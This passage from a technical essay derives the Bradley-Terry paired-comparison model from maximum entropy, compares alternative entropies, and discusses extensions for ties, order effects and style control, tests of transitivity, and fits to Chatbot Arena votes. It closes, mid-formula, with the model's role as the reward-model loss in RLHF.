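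The solution is the only maximum for the scheduled pairs, because h is strictly concave and the conditions are linear. Aldous and Kolesnik show that in round-robins whose totals allow finite strengths, the maximum cannot lie at a probability of 0 or 1. The slope of h is infinite at those values, so if some result were certain, shifting the probabilities slightly around a suitable cycle would raise the entropy without changing any total.

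The multipliers also show how quickly the maximum entropy changes with the win totals. In the example, the log-strengths of A and C differ by 0.543, so moving 0.01 of an expected win per round from C to A lowers the maximum entropy by about 0.0054 nats. The further A's log-strength is above C's, the more the same change reduces uncertainty about the results.

The entropy H has no term for a pair that is never compared, so the derivation gives no probability for samples 3 and 4 in Dykstra's taste test. If we add a single comparison between them and leave the conditions on the other 372 comparisons unchanged, maximum entropy gives each sample a probability of 0.5 of winning, whereas the fitted strengths give sample 3 a probability of 0.62.

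### Three tables compared

The next table gives three sets of probabilities that all lead to win totals of 12, 10 and 8. The last row is the entropy of one round, in which each pair meets once.

| | Table 1's frequencies | Table 2's frequencies | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.567 |
| B beats C | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.567 |
| A beats C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.633 |
| **Entropy (nats)** | **1.674** | **2.019** | **2.026** |

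The fitted model has the most entropy, as it must, but Table 2 has almost as much. Table 1 has much less because two of its comparisons are quite predictable.

The fitted model's negative log-likelihood, divided by the ten rounds, is also 2.026 for the results in both Table 1 and Table 2. The two tables give the same value because the log-likelihood depends on the results only through the win totals. This value equals the entropy for the same reason, since the entropy is the average negative log-likelihood per round for results drawn from the model, and those results have the same win totals on average.

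When results follow one set of probabilities and we measure surprise with another, the average surprise can't be lower than the entropy of the first set. So for any choice of strengths, the negative log-likelihood per round is at least as large as the entropy of every table with the right totals. Equal strengths give 2.079, and log-strengths of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 give 2.061, both above the entropies of all three tables. Maximising entropy raises the entropy to 2.026, and maximising likelihood lowers the negative log-likelihood to the same value. Mathematicians call such a pair of problems dual.

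The difference between a table's entropy and the model's entropy of 2.026 measures how badly the model fits the table. For Table 1 the difference is 0.352 nats per round. Doubling it and multiplying by the ten rounds gives 7.0, the usual statistic for testing the model against one with a separate probability for each pair. This is above the 5 per cent threshold of 3.8. For Table 2 the statistic is only 0.13.

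### Sufficiency, likelihood and entropy

The derivation so far assumed that the comparisons are independent, but this assumption is unnecessary. Let x be a complete record of who won each comparison on the schedule, and W_i(x) item i's win total in that record. Now consider every possible distribution over complete records, including those in which one result affects the next. For given expected totals, the distribution with the most entropy is

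P(x) = exp(Σ_i λ_i W_i(x)) / Z(λ),

where Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z(λ) is the product of (π_i + π_j) over all comparisons, so P(x) is the Bradley-Terry likelihood of the record, and the comparisons are independent. Any dependence between them would lower the entropy without being needed to match the totals.

Taking logarithms gives

log P(x) = Σ_i λ_i W_i(x) − log Z(λ),

which is the exponential-family form from earlier. As before, the win totals are sufficient, and the likelihood peaks where expected and observed totals agree. The same form explains the entropy result. Because log P(x) is a linear function of the totals, the fitted model's average surprise is the same for every distribution with the right expected totals, which is why the fitted model has the most entropy.

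Hamilton and colleagues point out that this is a general feature of exponential families. Once we have chosen the statistics, maximum entropy and maximum likelihood under the observed-equals-expected condition lead to the same model, in which the chosen statistics are sufficient. These derivations are therefore not separate pieces of evidence for Bradley-Terry, because they all start by treating the win totals as the relevant summary. If we added the number of home wins to the summary, they would all lead to the same new model instead.

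### Joe's argument from likelihood

Joe also derived the model from likelihood. In Hamilton and colleagues' version, p_ij is an unknown function f(λ_i, λ_j) of the two items' strengths. At the maximum of the likelihood, every item k satisfies

Σ_j [c_kj ∂log p_kj/∂λ_k + c_jk ∂log p_jk/∂λ_k] = 0.

We can write the observed-equals-expected condition in a similar form:

Σ_j [c_kj (1 − p_kj) − c_jk p_kj] = 0.

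The two equations agree if their terms match for each pair, so that ∂log p_kj/∂λ_k = 1 − p_kj. Then ∂p_kj/∂λ_k = p_kj(1 − p_kj), whose solution is the logistic function. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that Bradley-Terry is the likelihood-maximising model.

This does not yet prove that the model is unique, because two sums can both be zero even if their terms differ. Bradley-Terry also does not always have the highest likelihood among models that reproduce the totals. A rule that gives the stronger item a 0.6 probability of winning every comparison also reproduces the totals in Table 2, with a negative log-likelihood of 2.019 per round, lower than Bradley-Terry's 2.026.

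The argument becomes a proof if we require maximum likelihood to reproduce the win totals for every possible set of results, and not only for the results at hand. Consider models in which the probability is a smooth, increasing function F of the difference in strength. For these models, the likelihood equation is

Σ_j a_kj (c_kj − m_kj p_kj) = 0,

where the weight a_kj is F′/(F(1 − F)), evaluated at the difference between k and j. With three items, let r, s and t be the gaps between observed and expected wins for A over B, B over C and C over A. The expected totals are right only if r = s = t. The likelihood is at its maximum only if

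a_AB r = a_BC s = a_AC t.

For results with nonzero gaps, such as those in Table 1, both can hold only if the three weights are equal. This must be true for strengths of any size, so the weight is a constant. F′ is therefore proportional to F(1 − F), which means F is logistic.

Under this premise, Bradley-Terry is the only model of this kind whose maximum-likelihood fit always reproduces the win totals. This is a reason to use it only if there is a good case for requiring expected wins to match observed wins, and that case is stronger for ranking a finished season than for forecasting.

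### The smallest worst-case loss

*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) explains maximum entropy as a way to limit losses. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability for each comparison and then incurs a log loss of −log q, where q is the probability the forecast gave to the actual results. The forecaster knows nothing about the true probabilities except the expected win totals, and wants to minimise the worst-case expected loss.

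In the three-item example, the table shows the expected loss per round for three forecasts. The columns give different possibilities for the true probabilities.

| Forecast | Truth: Table 1 | Truth: Table 2 | Truth: fitted model | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1's frequencies | 1.674 | 2.309 | 2.413 | 3.581 |
| Table 2's frequencies | 1.938 | 2.019 | 2.032 | 2.181 |
| Fitted model | 2.026 | 2.026 | 2.026 | 2.026 |

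The worst case for the first two forecasts is a strong cycle that runs opposite to the one in Table 1. B beats A four times in five, C beats B four times in five, and A always beats C. These probabilities also give the right win totals.

The fitted model has the same expected loss, 2.026 nats per round, for any true probabilities that match the win totals. Any other forecast has a higher expected loss if the fitted model is true, so the Bradley-Terry forecast has the smallest worst-case loss. The same mathematics applies to data compression, where the loss is the length of a coded message. A code based on the fitted model uses an average of 2.92 bits per round (2.026 nats) for any true probabilities with these totals.

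Grünwald and Dawid trace the result at least to Flemming Topsøe in 1979. They take no position on whether anyone should maximise entropy, and warn that worst-case methods have their own problems. One problem here is that an analyst usually has more information than the forecaster in this game. Someone who has seen Table 1 has good reason to doubt that A always beats C, and gains little from protection against that possibility. The guarantee is more useful to someone who has only the win totals and the schedule.

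### Other entropies give other models

Hamilton and colleagues describe maximising entropy as, roughly speaking, minimising the assumptions in the model. This is a weaker reason to prefer Bradley-Terry than it seems, because Joe (1988) showed in *Majorization, Entropy and Paired Comparisons* that Thurstone-Mosteller is also a maximum-entropy model, under a different entropy function.

Suppose we replace h with another function g that curves downwards and treats the two items alike, so that g(p) = g(1 − p). Lagrange's method works as before, and gives

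−g′(p_ij) = λ_i − λ_j,

as long as the solution lies strictly between 0 and 1. The link function is therefore −g′. For Shannon's entropy, −h′(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), which is the logit.

To obtain the probit, let φ and Φ be the standard normal density and distribution function, and set g(p) = φ(z), where z = Φ⁻¹(p). Since dz/dp = 1/φ(z) and φ′(z) = −zφ(z), the chain rule gives g′(p) = −z. Therefore −g′(p) = Φ⁻¹(p), which is the Thurstone-Mosteller link.

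Aldous and Kolesnik mention a function that leads to the Cauchy curve. Another simple choice is g(p) = p(1 − p), which gives a straight line. To compare them, suppose again that each pair meets ten times, but A, B and C win 18, 10 and 2 times.

| Function g(p) | Curve | A beats B, and B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon's entropy | Logistic | 0.837 | 0.963 |
| Normal density at the quantile of p | Normal | 0.829 | 0.971 |
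| log sin(πp), with π = 3.14… | Cauchy | 0.869 | 0.931 |
| p(1 − p) | Straight line | 0.800 | 1.000 |

All four sets of probabilities reproduce the win totals, but C's chance of beating A ranges from zero to almost 7 per cent. The straight line would give A a probability above 1 of beating C, so the maximum sets that probability to 1. Shannon's entropy prevents a maximum at 0 or 1 because its slope is infinite there.

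We can also reverse the rule by integrating the link function of any smooth, increasing and symmetric curve to find a g for which that curve is the maximum-entropy model. Maximum entropy therefore can't single out the logistic curve unless we have a reason to prefer Shannon's entropy.

One possible reason to use Shannon's entropy is the way it corresponds to penalizing bad forecasts. Grünwald and Dawid show that each loss function has its own entropy, which is the lowest expected loss of someone who knows the true probabilities. Log loss leads to Shannon's entropy, and squared error leads to p(1 − p). Log loss is a natural choice in data compression and some kinds of gambling. It also makes the maximum-entropy and maximum-likelihood fits the same. With the normal-density function as the entropy, the maximum-entropy fit still reproduces the win totals, but the maximum-likelihood fit of the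 Thurstone-Mosteller model generally doesn't.

Some also argue that Shannon's entropy is the only reasonable one. *Entropic Inference* (Caticha, 2012) derives it from requirements for a general method of inference. For example, if we believe two systems are independent and learn something about one, including the other in the analysis should make no difference. *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (Uffink, 1997) reviews such arguments and finds that the proofs either contain flaws or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. The Rényi entropies, a wider family that includes Shannon's, meet the requirements Uffink considers reasonable.

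In the three-item example, the choice of entropy affects whether the comparisons are independent. If we maximise the Rényi entropy of order 2 for the same totals of 12, 10 and 8, which means minimising the sum of the squared probabilities of the eight possible rounds, the probability that A beats C is 0.633, almost the same as before. But it falls to 0.618 if we learn that A beat B in that round. The totals give us no reason to expect that a win over B would make A less likely to beat C. This seems a good reason to prefer Shannon's entropy for comparisons that take place separately, though it relies on a prior belief that separate comparisons don't influence each other.

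The answer also depends on which distribution's entropy we maximise. Aldous and Kolesnik proposed a rival model in which each team scores a random number of goals, the higher score wins, and a fair coin decides ties. They constrain the goal distributions so that a team's expected number of wins equals its expected number of goals. Guo and colleagues show how to choose suitable distributions by optimising an entropy. In the three-item example, maximising the entropy of the goal distributions gives A a probability of 0.5670 against B and 0.6330 against C, compared with 0.5675 and 0.6325 under Bradley-Terry. The goal model's probabilities don't exactly follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

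### Luce's doubts

In 1959, Luce doubted that maximum entropy applies to choice. Psychologists had enthusiastically taken up information theory after 1948 to study reaction times and the perception of patterns, but their interest faded within two decades or so. Nelson's *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain*, drawing on a later paper by Luce, attributes the decline partly to the difficulty of measuring how uncertain people feel and of relating that uncertainty to how good or bad the outcomes are for them. Luce also objected that the options in information theory are neutral labels with no internal structure.

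This last objection clearly applies here, because the entropy of a table depends only on its probabilities. The entropy would be the same whether the three items were a pony and two almost identical bicycles or three unrelated gifts, yet the similarity between the bicycles strongly affects how often people choose each one.

Jaynes's interpretation avoids part of the difficulty. For him, entropy measures the uncertainty of the person making the inference, so an analyst can maximise it without believing that tasters or voters maximise anything. But this also weakens the principle as a theory of choice. If the formula describes what an analyst should believe given only the win totals, we have no particular reason to expect people's actual choice probabilities to follow it, and must check it against the results for each pair.

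### Sample averages and expectations

Another objection concerns how data are turned into conditions. Jaynes's principle starts from facts about probabilities, but A's 12 wins are data, so Henery and Joe set A's expected total equal to the observed one. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, points out that other ways of turning data into conditions can lead to very different probabilities, and that Jaynes's argument for the usual way is unsatisfactory.

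The problem is clearest in small samples. For example, the newcomer who won all three games gets a win probability of 1, so the outcome has zero entropy, even though the maximum-entropy distribution is supposed to leave outcomes as uncertain as possible.

Caticha agrees that sample averages are not expected values, and considers equating them a misuse of maximum entropy that can lead to wrong inferences when the sample is small. He argues that we should first identify a relevant expectation, then maximise entropy with its value as a free parameter. This produces a family of distributions, whose parameters we estimate from the data by ordinary Bayesian methods. The estimated expectation equals the sample average plus a prior-dependent correction that shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

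For paired comparisons, this means that maximum entropy gives the Bradley-Terry formula, and the analyst is free to estimate the strengths with a prior or penalty. The formula doesn't depend on matching the totals exactly. Suppose each expected total need only be within one win of the observed total. In the example, the maximum-entropy probabilities still follow the formula, but the expected totals are 11, 10 and 9, and A's chance of beating C falls from 0.633 to 0.567.

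*Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2005) proposes a related remedy. It treats the conditions as uncertain numbers that become less uncertain as the sample grows, and calculates the resulting uncertainty in the probabilities. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) presents the maximum-entropy principle as a special case of Bayesian inference, with a prior that favours high entropy.

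Another reply uses Bayes's rule to condition on the observed averages instead of replacing them with expectations. *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning* (2011) cites a theorem that, as the sample grows, the result approaches the distribution with the same averages that is closest to the starting one in relative entropy. If all outcomes were equally likely at the start, this is the maximum-entropy distribution.

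We can check this with the totals 12, 10 and 8. Suppose all 30 comparisons are tosses of a fair coin and we learn only the win totals. The nine possible tables then have the relative probabilities described earlier, and A wins an average of 5.67 of its ten comparisons with B and 6.33 of its ten with C. The Bradley-Terry fit gives the same figures to two decimal places.

However, these averages describe the 30 comparisons already made. Someone who believed those comparisons were fair coin tosses would still give A an even chance in the next one. To use the averages as a forecast, we have to assume that the win totals reflect lasting differences between the items.

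None of these replies explains why the conditions should involve win totals in particular. Caticha notes that anyone with the data can calculate the average of any function of them, and that the entropy method provides no way to choose among these averages. A's overall share of wins is an average, and so is the share of comparisons that A won against B. If we add a condition of the second kind for every pair in Table 1, only Table 1's own frequencies satisfy them all, and their entropy is 1.674. The Bradley-Terry model results from imposing the win totals and leaving out the conditions for individual pairs.

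## What the model assumes, read from its constraints

A maximum entropy model is built from a list of totals it must reproduce, so we can tell from the list what the model leaves out. The Bradley-Terry model reproduces only each item's number of wins and treats every other pattern in the results as noise.

Ten items form 45 pairs, which could have 45 unrelated probabilities, but the Bradley-Terry model has only nine free parameters. The other 36 numbers measure how far the odds depart from Good's rule around cycles. The model still has nine parameters when real experiments vary in more ways. If it matters which item appears first, there are 90 probabilities instead of 45. Also allowing ties doubles that to 180, and 30 judges with different tastes would raise it to 5,400.

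The table lists the main patterns that the model leaves out. For most of them we can add another total for the model to match, and maximum entropy then supplies the extra parameters.

| Pattern left out | Total to add | Extra parameters for n items |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles | Each item's wins over each opponent | Up to (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 |
| Order of presentation | Wins by the item shown first | 1 |
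| Ties | Number of ties | 1 |
| Differences between judges | Each item's wins with each group of judges | n − 1 per additional group |
| Change over time | Each item's wins in each period | n − 1 per additional period |
| Dependence between comparisons | No total of this kind helps | – |
| Results that affect which comparisons are recorded | No total of this kind helps | – |

### What an added total can't repair

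Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, illustrates the last two rows. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how it works. A visitor writes a prompt and receives answers from two models, labelled only A and B. The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", then learns the models' names. The platform chooses which models appear and publishes a leaderboard based on the votes.

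Each total in the upper rows is a sum over single comparisons, counting things such as who won or which answer came first. Maximum entropy with totals of this kind makes the comparisons independent, so it can't represent correlation between one person's votes. We could instead constrain how often two votes by the same person agree, but then we would need to know who cast each vote, and the model would no longer be just a table of pairwise probabilities. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the Arena data don't identify voters and that one person may have voted several times. If each vote on its own still follows the model, this dependence doesn't bias the estimated strengths, but it makes them less certain than they would be with the same number of independent votes.

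*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) points out that Arena can use earlier votes to choose pairs without invalidating the likelihood. But the estimates can be biased if results determine which comparisons enter the record. Suppose a developer privately tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest-scoring one. If each score has a standard error of 10 Elo points, the published score will be about 15 points too high on average. No total calculated from the published votes can correct this, because the votes on the other nine versions are missing. The paper cites work from 2025 that documented private testing on Arena.

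Change over time is easier to deal with, and some changes require no adjustment to the model. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that people have become more demanding of language models. If higher standards lower a voter's opinion of both answers equally, the effect cancels out in the comparison and appears only in the "both are bad" votes. A new preference for shorter answers would not cancel out, but we could capture it by matching win totals month by month.

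### The item shown first

To allow for order effects, let m_ij be the number of comparisons in which i appears first and j second, and let p_ij be the probability that i wins one of these. The probabilities p_ij and p_ji now describe different situations and needn't add up to 1. We match each item's win total as before, and also require the expected number of wins by first-shown items to equal the observed number, F:

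Σ_(i≠j) m_ij p_ij = F.

Call the multiplier for this condition δ. As before, setting the derivative with respect to p_ij to zero gives

log((1 − p_ij)/p_ij) + λ_i − λ_j + δ = 0,

so p_ij = σ(λ_i − λ_j + δ). Appearing first multiplies an item's odds by e^δ, whatever the pair.

Home advantage in sport has the same form. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to the BradleyTerry2 package, fits it to games between seven baseball teams. The estimate of δ is 0.302, which multiplies the home team's odds by 1.35 and gives it a 57.5 per cent chance against an equal opponent. Adding δ reduces the deviance from 44.05 to 38.64. Deviance measures misfit as twice the log-likelihood lost compared with a model that has a separate probability for every pair and venue. The drop of 5.41 is above the 5 per cent significance threshold of 3.84 for one parameter. The remaining deviance is close to the 35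 we would expect by chance if the model were right.

The added parameter hardly changes the team strengths. Milwaukee's log-strength relative to Baltimore's goes from 1.58 to 1.62. The parameter would matter much more if some teams played mostly at home. If two equal teams met only at one team's ground, the plain model would give the home team odds of 1.35, and adding δ would not help, because the results would not distinguish the advantage from the team's strength. Adding δ also assumes the advantage is the same for every team. Matching each team's home wins and away wins separately removes this assumption but gives every team two strengths.

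### Ties and Davidson's model

With ties, each comparison has three possible results. Let d_ij be the probability of a tie, so that p_ij + p_ji + d_ij = 1. We now match each item's points, counting a tie as half a win, and the total number of ties. The entropy of one comparison is

−p_ij log p_ij − p_ji log p_ji − d_ij log d_ij.

Let λ_i be the multiplier for item i's points and τ the multiplier for the number of ties. A win by i contributes one point to i. A tie contributes half a point to each item and one to the number of ties. Setting the derivatives to zero therefore gives

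log p_ij = λ_i − κ,
log p_ji = λ_j − κ,
log d_ij = (λ_i + λ_j)/2 + τ − κ,

where κ has the same value in all three lines and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing ν for e^τ, we get

p_ij = π_i / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_i π_j)),
d_ij = ν√(π_i π_j) / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_i π_j)).

R. R. Davidson proposed this model in 1970. Two equally strong items tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), and ties become rarer as the strengths move apart. If we matched the points but not the number of ties, τ would be zero and ν would be 1, so equally strong items would tie a third of the time regardless of the data.

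Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, considers two players who meet 72 times and score 48 points to 24. If there were no draws, the first player is twice as strong as the second. If the first player won 32 games, lost 8 and drew 32, the score is the same, but Davidson's model gives a tie parameter of ν = 2 and makes the first player four times as strong. Edwards considers this undesirable and proposes estimating the strengths first, in a way consistent with counting a draw as half a win, and then estimating ν.

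The discrepancy is largely a matter of scale. When ν is 2, the denominator equals (√π_i + √π_j)², and the expected number of points per game is √π_i/(√π_i + √π_j), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the square roots of the strengths. A strength ratio of 4 in Davidson's model then predicts the same 2-to-1 score as a ratio of 2 without draws. BradleyTerry2 reports that in several data sets, counting ties as half wins gave almost the same results as more sophisticated models, after rescaling. The difference in scale helps explain this. Strengths from data with different numbers of ties are not directly comparable, but the half-win method is usually good enough for a ranking.

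Glenn and David (1960) and Rao and Kupper (1967) modelled ties before Davidson did. According to Agresti (1992), all of them illustrated their models with the same experiment, in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon. Rao and Kupper's model assumes that judges declare a tie when two impressions are too close to tell apart. This explains ties more naturally than Davidson's model does, but points and ties are not sufficient statistics for the model, so the fitted totals generally differ from the observed ones.

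Joe also derived maximum-entropy models for order effects and ties, and applied them to professional baseball and hockey. He presented them as new and compared them with Rao and Kupper's model, Davidson's model, and a model for order effects by Davidson and Robert Beaver. Maximizing Shannon's entropy with the totals above fixed gives Davidson's model, so for ties Joe must have used a different entropy or different totals. He probably did the same for order effects, since Davidson and Beaver's model also multiplies the odds by a constant.

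### Adjusting a leaderboard for style

Voters may favour long or heavily formatted answers even when the content is no better. In August 2024 Chatbot Arena's developers introduced style control, which, according to Bakshi and colleagues, includes the two answers' length and formatting in each comparison. This is the same kind of correction as for order effects.

Take length alone, and let x be the length of the first answer minus the length of the second. The added condition is that the sum of x over the comparisons the first answer wins should have its observed value. This is equivalent to matching how much longer winning answers are than losing ones on average. The maximum-entropy model is then

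log(p/(1 − p)) = λ_i − λ_j + βx,

where β is the new multiplier. Each formatting feature, such as the number of headings, adds another term. The leaderboard ranks the models by λ, which describes how they would compare if their answers had the same style.

Suppose β is 0.3 when we measure length in standard deviations, and one language model's answers are one standard deviation longer than those of an otherwise equal rival. The longer answers win 57 per cent of the time. The plain Bradley-Terry model rates the language model that wrote them 52 Elo points higher, while the length-adjusted version rates the two equally.

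Whether the adjusted ranking is fairer depends on why longer answers win. If they contain more useful information, the adjustment removes part of what makes the model good. We can't tell from the votes alone why longer answers win, because β measures only the association between length and winning. Estimating β also requires the difference in length to vary from prompt to prompt, because if a model's answers were always longer by the same amount, we couldn't separate the effect of length from the model's strength.

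### Strong stochastic transitivity

A table of probabilities can break Good's rule and still put the items in a consistent order. The usual definition of a consistent order is strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if p_ij and p_jk are both at least 1/2, then

p_ik ≥ max(p_ij, p_jk).

If A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 60 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model requires A to beat C about 69 per cent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least 60 per cent of the time, and weak stochastic transitivity at least 50 per cent.

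The strong condition holds exactly when the items can be ordered so that a higher item does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent. Every model in which the chance of winning rises with the difference between the two items' scores has this property. Aldous and Kolesnik describe a more general theorem of Joe's for round-robins. If we fix only the win totals and maximise any strictly concave function of the probabilities, the solution is strongly transitive. Replacing entropy with another such function therefore changes the win-probability curve, but the result still has a consistent order.

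Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) show in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* that strong transitivity allows far more patterns of pairwise probabilities than Bradley-Terry or Thurstone's model, and give examples that both models fit poorly. But strong transitivity is still demanding. In the earlier example of the pony and the two bicycles, it requires the bicycle with the bell to beat the pony at least 99 times in 100, which is just as implausible as the Bradley-Terry prediction.

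### What tests can detect

A test of fit needs a schedule with cycles. Singh and Davidov (2026) prove in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that their measure of misfit is always zero when the schedule has no cycles, so the model fits perfectly even if it is false.

Even with a complete schedule, some tests are weak. The classic test, published by Kendall and Babington Smith in 1940, counts sets of three items whose majority preferences form a cycle. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and added cyclic preferences to two sets of three. The 1940 test detected the cycles in 8 per cent of simulations, while their own test, which combines the discrepancies across all pairs, detected them in 82 per cent. Their test also uses the size of each win, which the 1940 test ignores. A version of the 1940 test that uses it too reached 50 per cent.

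Failing to find a violation is not evidence of transitivity either. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) therefore reverses the usual test and starts from the hypothesis that weak transitivity fails. The test rejects this hypothesis only if the data are clearly incompatible with a cycle in every set of three items. The three 6–4 results in Table 2 are transitive, but the test statistic is only 0.40, far below the 5 per cent threshold of 4.23, because A could easily be no better than C. At the same percentages, rejecting the hypothesis would take about 105 comparisons of each pair.

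### Results on real comparisons

The model does fit some large data sets. One example in BradleyTerry2 contains 3,727 citations between four statistics journals. A journal "wins" each time the other journal in the pair cites it. The deviance is 4.29, below the threshold of 7.81, even though citations in the same paper are hardly independent.

Tests on sports data often reject the single-score model. Singh and Davidov tested nine seasons of NBA basketball and rejected it in all of them, with a p-value of 0.045 in 2023–24 and below 0.001 in every other season. They also identified 12 of the 30 teams in 2023–24 as part of cycles, but this count is less convincing because teams that meet only a few times often form cycles by chance. Their model omits home advantage, which could explain some of the misfit.

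*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* rejects the Bradley-Terry model on all eight of its data sets, which include chess, Go, tennis and Arena votes. For most of them, its test estimates strengths from part of the data and adds the two players' estimates as extra predictors for the remaining games. The difference between these estimates is already in the model, so only their sum adds information. The test therefore detects whether the first-listed player's chances depend on the two players' combined strength. An advantage from moving first could produce such a pattern in chess or Go, so these rejections don't necessarily indicate cycles.

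In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh (2025) fitted Bradley-Terry strengths to half of the Arena votes on language models and measured how far the other half departed from the predictions. They set a threshold that data simulated from the Bradley-Terry model would exceed 5 per cent of the time. About 10 per cent of random splits exceeded it for small groups of the most frequently compared language models, and about 60 per cent did for 21 models. Thurstone's model did no better, so the shape of the curve was not the main problem. Makur and Singh kept track of which answer came first, so order effects may have contributed.

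Bakshi and colleagues tested a more specific prediction. If people compare similar options mainly on the few points where they differ, as with the two bicycles, votes between related language models should be more lopsided than the models' strengths imply. They started with 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs. They then multiplied the difference in log-strength by a factor k, which they estimated for each kind of relationship and fixed at 1 for unrelated models. The estimates were 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes in one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7 per cent of 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3 per cent.

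The likelihood-ratio statistic for the three factors was 178, against a threshold of 7.8. The votes varied about 1.7 times as much as independent votes with the fitted probabilities would, but dividing the statistic by 1.7 still left 104. The factor for versions falls from 1.37 to 1.21 if Davidson's model includes every tie, but all the checks on the main data gave effects in the same direction. Later data, covering 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025, gave factors of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17.

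The repair for this misfit replaces the win totals, whereas the earlier repairs added another total to them. If we knew the factors, the sufficient statistic would be a weighted win total, in which a win over another version of the same model counts 1.37 times as much as a win over an unrelated model.

Arena votes also appear to break strong transitivity. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists examples among the observed frequencies, although GPT-4 beat every other model in the selection more than half the time. Observed frequencies can break the condition by chance, so these examples alone don't show that the true probabilities break it. The evidence is stronger for choices that language models make themselves. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds significant violations in every model and data set it tests, even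 after controlling for the order and labels of the options, and independent noise around a single ranking can't explain them.

### When a rejected model is still useful

With a million votes, a test can detect errors that make little practical difference. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the Arena scores for related models, the rank correlation with the original leaderboard was 0.9999, and no model moved by more than 8 Elo points. About 89 per cent of the votes were between unrelated models, so the errors for related models had little influence on the ranking. These errors matter more to a company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. In simulations, about 260 direct votes between the two versions estimated this win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes comparing them with other models left an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many votes there were.

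Which method predicts best depends on how much data each player has. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* compares rating methods by log loss, where lower is better and always predicting 50 per cent scores 0.693. In tennis, with about 50 matches per player, Elo scored 0.624, and a method that used each pair's own past record scored 0.682. Most pairs had met too rarely for their records to be informative, so estimating many probabilities caused more error than using a false model. In the card game Hearthstone, where 27 competitors had about 4,600 games each, a method with several numbers per competitor scored 0.685, better than Elo's 0.690. On Arena, with about 23,000 votes per model, all the methods were within 0.002 of each other.

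The fitted ranking can be badly wrong when few of the possible pairs play each other, even if the true order is consistent. Suppose A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.55, A beats C and C beats D with probability 0.6, and A and B each beat D with probability 0.9. These probabilities are strongly transitive, with A first and B second. But if the only games are A against C, C against D and B against D, the fitted strengths of A and B are 2.25 and 9 times that of D. The model therefore ranks B above A and gives B an 80 per cent chance of beating A, when the true chance is 45 per cent.

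Crippa and Fedchenko (2025) explain this error in *Partially Identified Rankings from Pairwise Interactions*. If the Bradley-Terry model is true, any connected schedule determines the ranking. If we assume only strong transitivity, the ranking is determined only if every two items either meet or share an opponent, and A and B do neither. No test could detect the error, because this schedule has no cycles. If B also played C as often as the other pairs met, the model would still rank B above A, but the schedule would contain a cycle through B, C and D, and with enough games a test would reject the model.

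## The model as the loss for training reward models

Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model to compare finished language models. AI developers also use this method while training a language model, when the items compared are individual responses to a prompt.

The training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI first trained the language model to imitate example answers written by people. Labellers then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers they preferred. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring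 answers more likely. A penalty limited how far the language model moved from the version trained on the example answers.

### From strengths to a network's score

In a reward model, the log-strength λ_i becomes r(x, y), the score that a network gives to response y to prompt x. The probability that a labeller prefers y_1 to y_2 is

σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)).

If the labeller chooses y⁺ and rejects y⁻, the loss for this comparison is

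−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The sum of the losses is the negative log-likelihood of the Bradley-Terry model, so minimising it is maximum likelihood estimation. The loss for one comparison is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if they score the same, and 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points lower. As in an Elo update, training on a comparison raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's, but it does so by changing the network's parameters instead of two ratings.

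Developers usually build the network by replacing a language model's output layer with one that produces a single number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that people can use this loss without believing that human values are a single number or follow a logistic curve. The score represents whatever the labellers were responding to in the answers they saw.

### From video clips to InstructGPT

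*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this loss to train simulated robots and systems that played Atari games. People watched two clips of a system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A clip's score was the sum of the network's rewards for each moment in it. If the two clips seemed equally good, each received half a win, and if people couldn't compare them, the researchers dropped the pair. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

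Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random. The predicted probability then becomes

0.9σ(r_1 − r_2) + 0.05,

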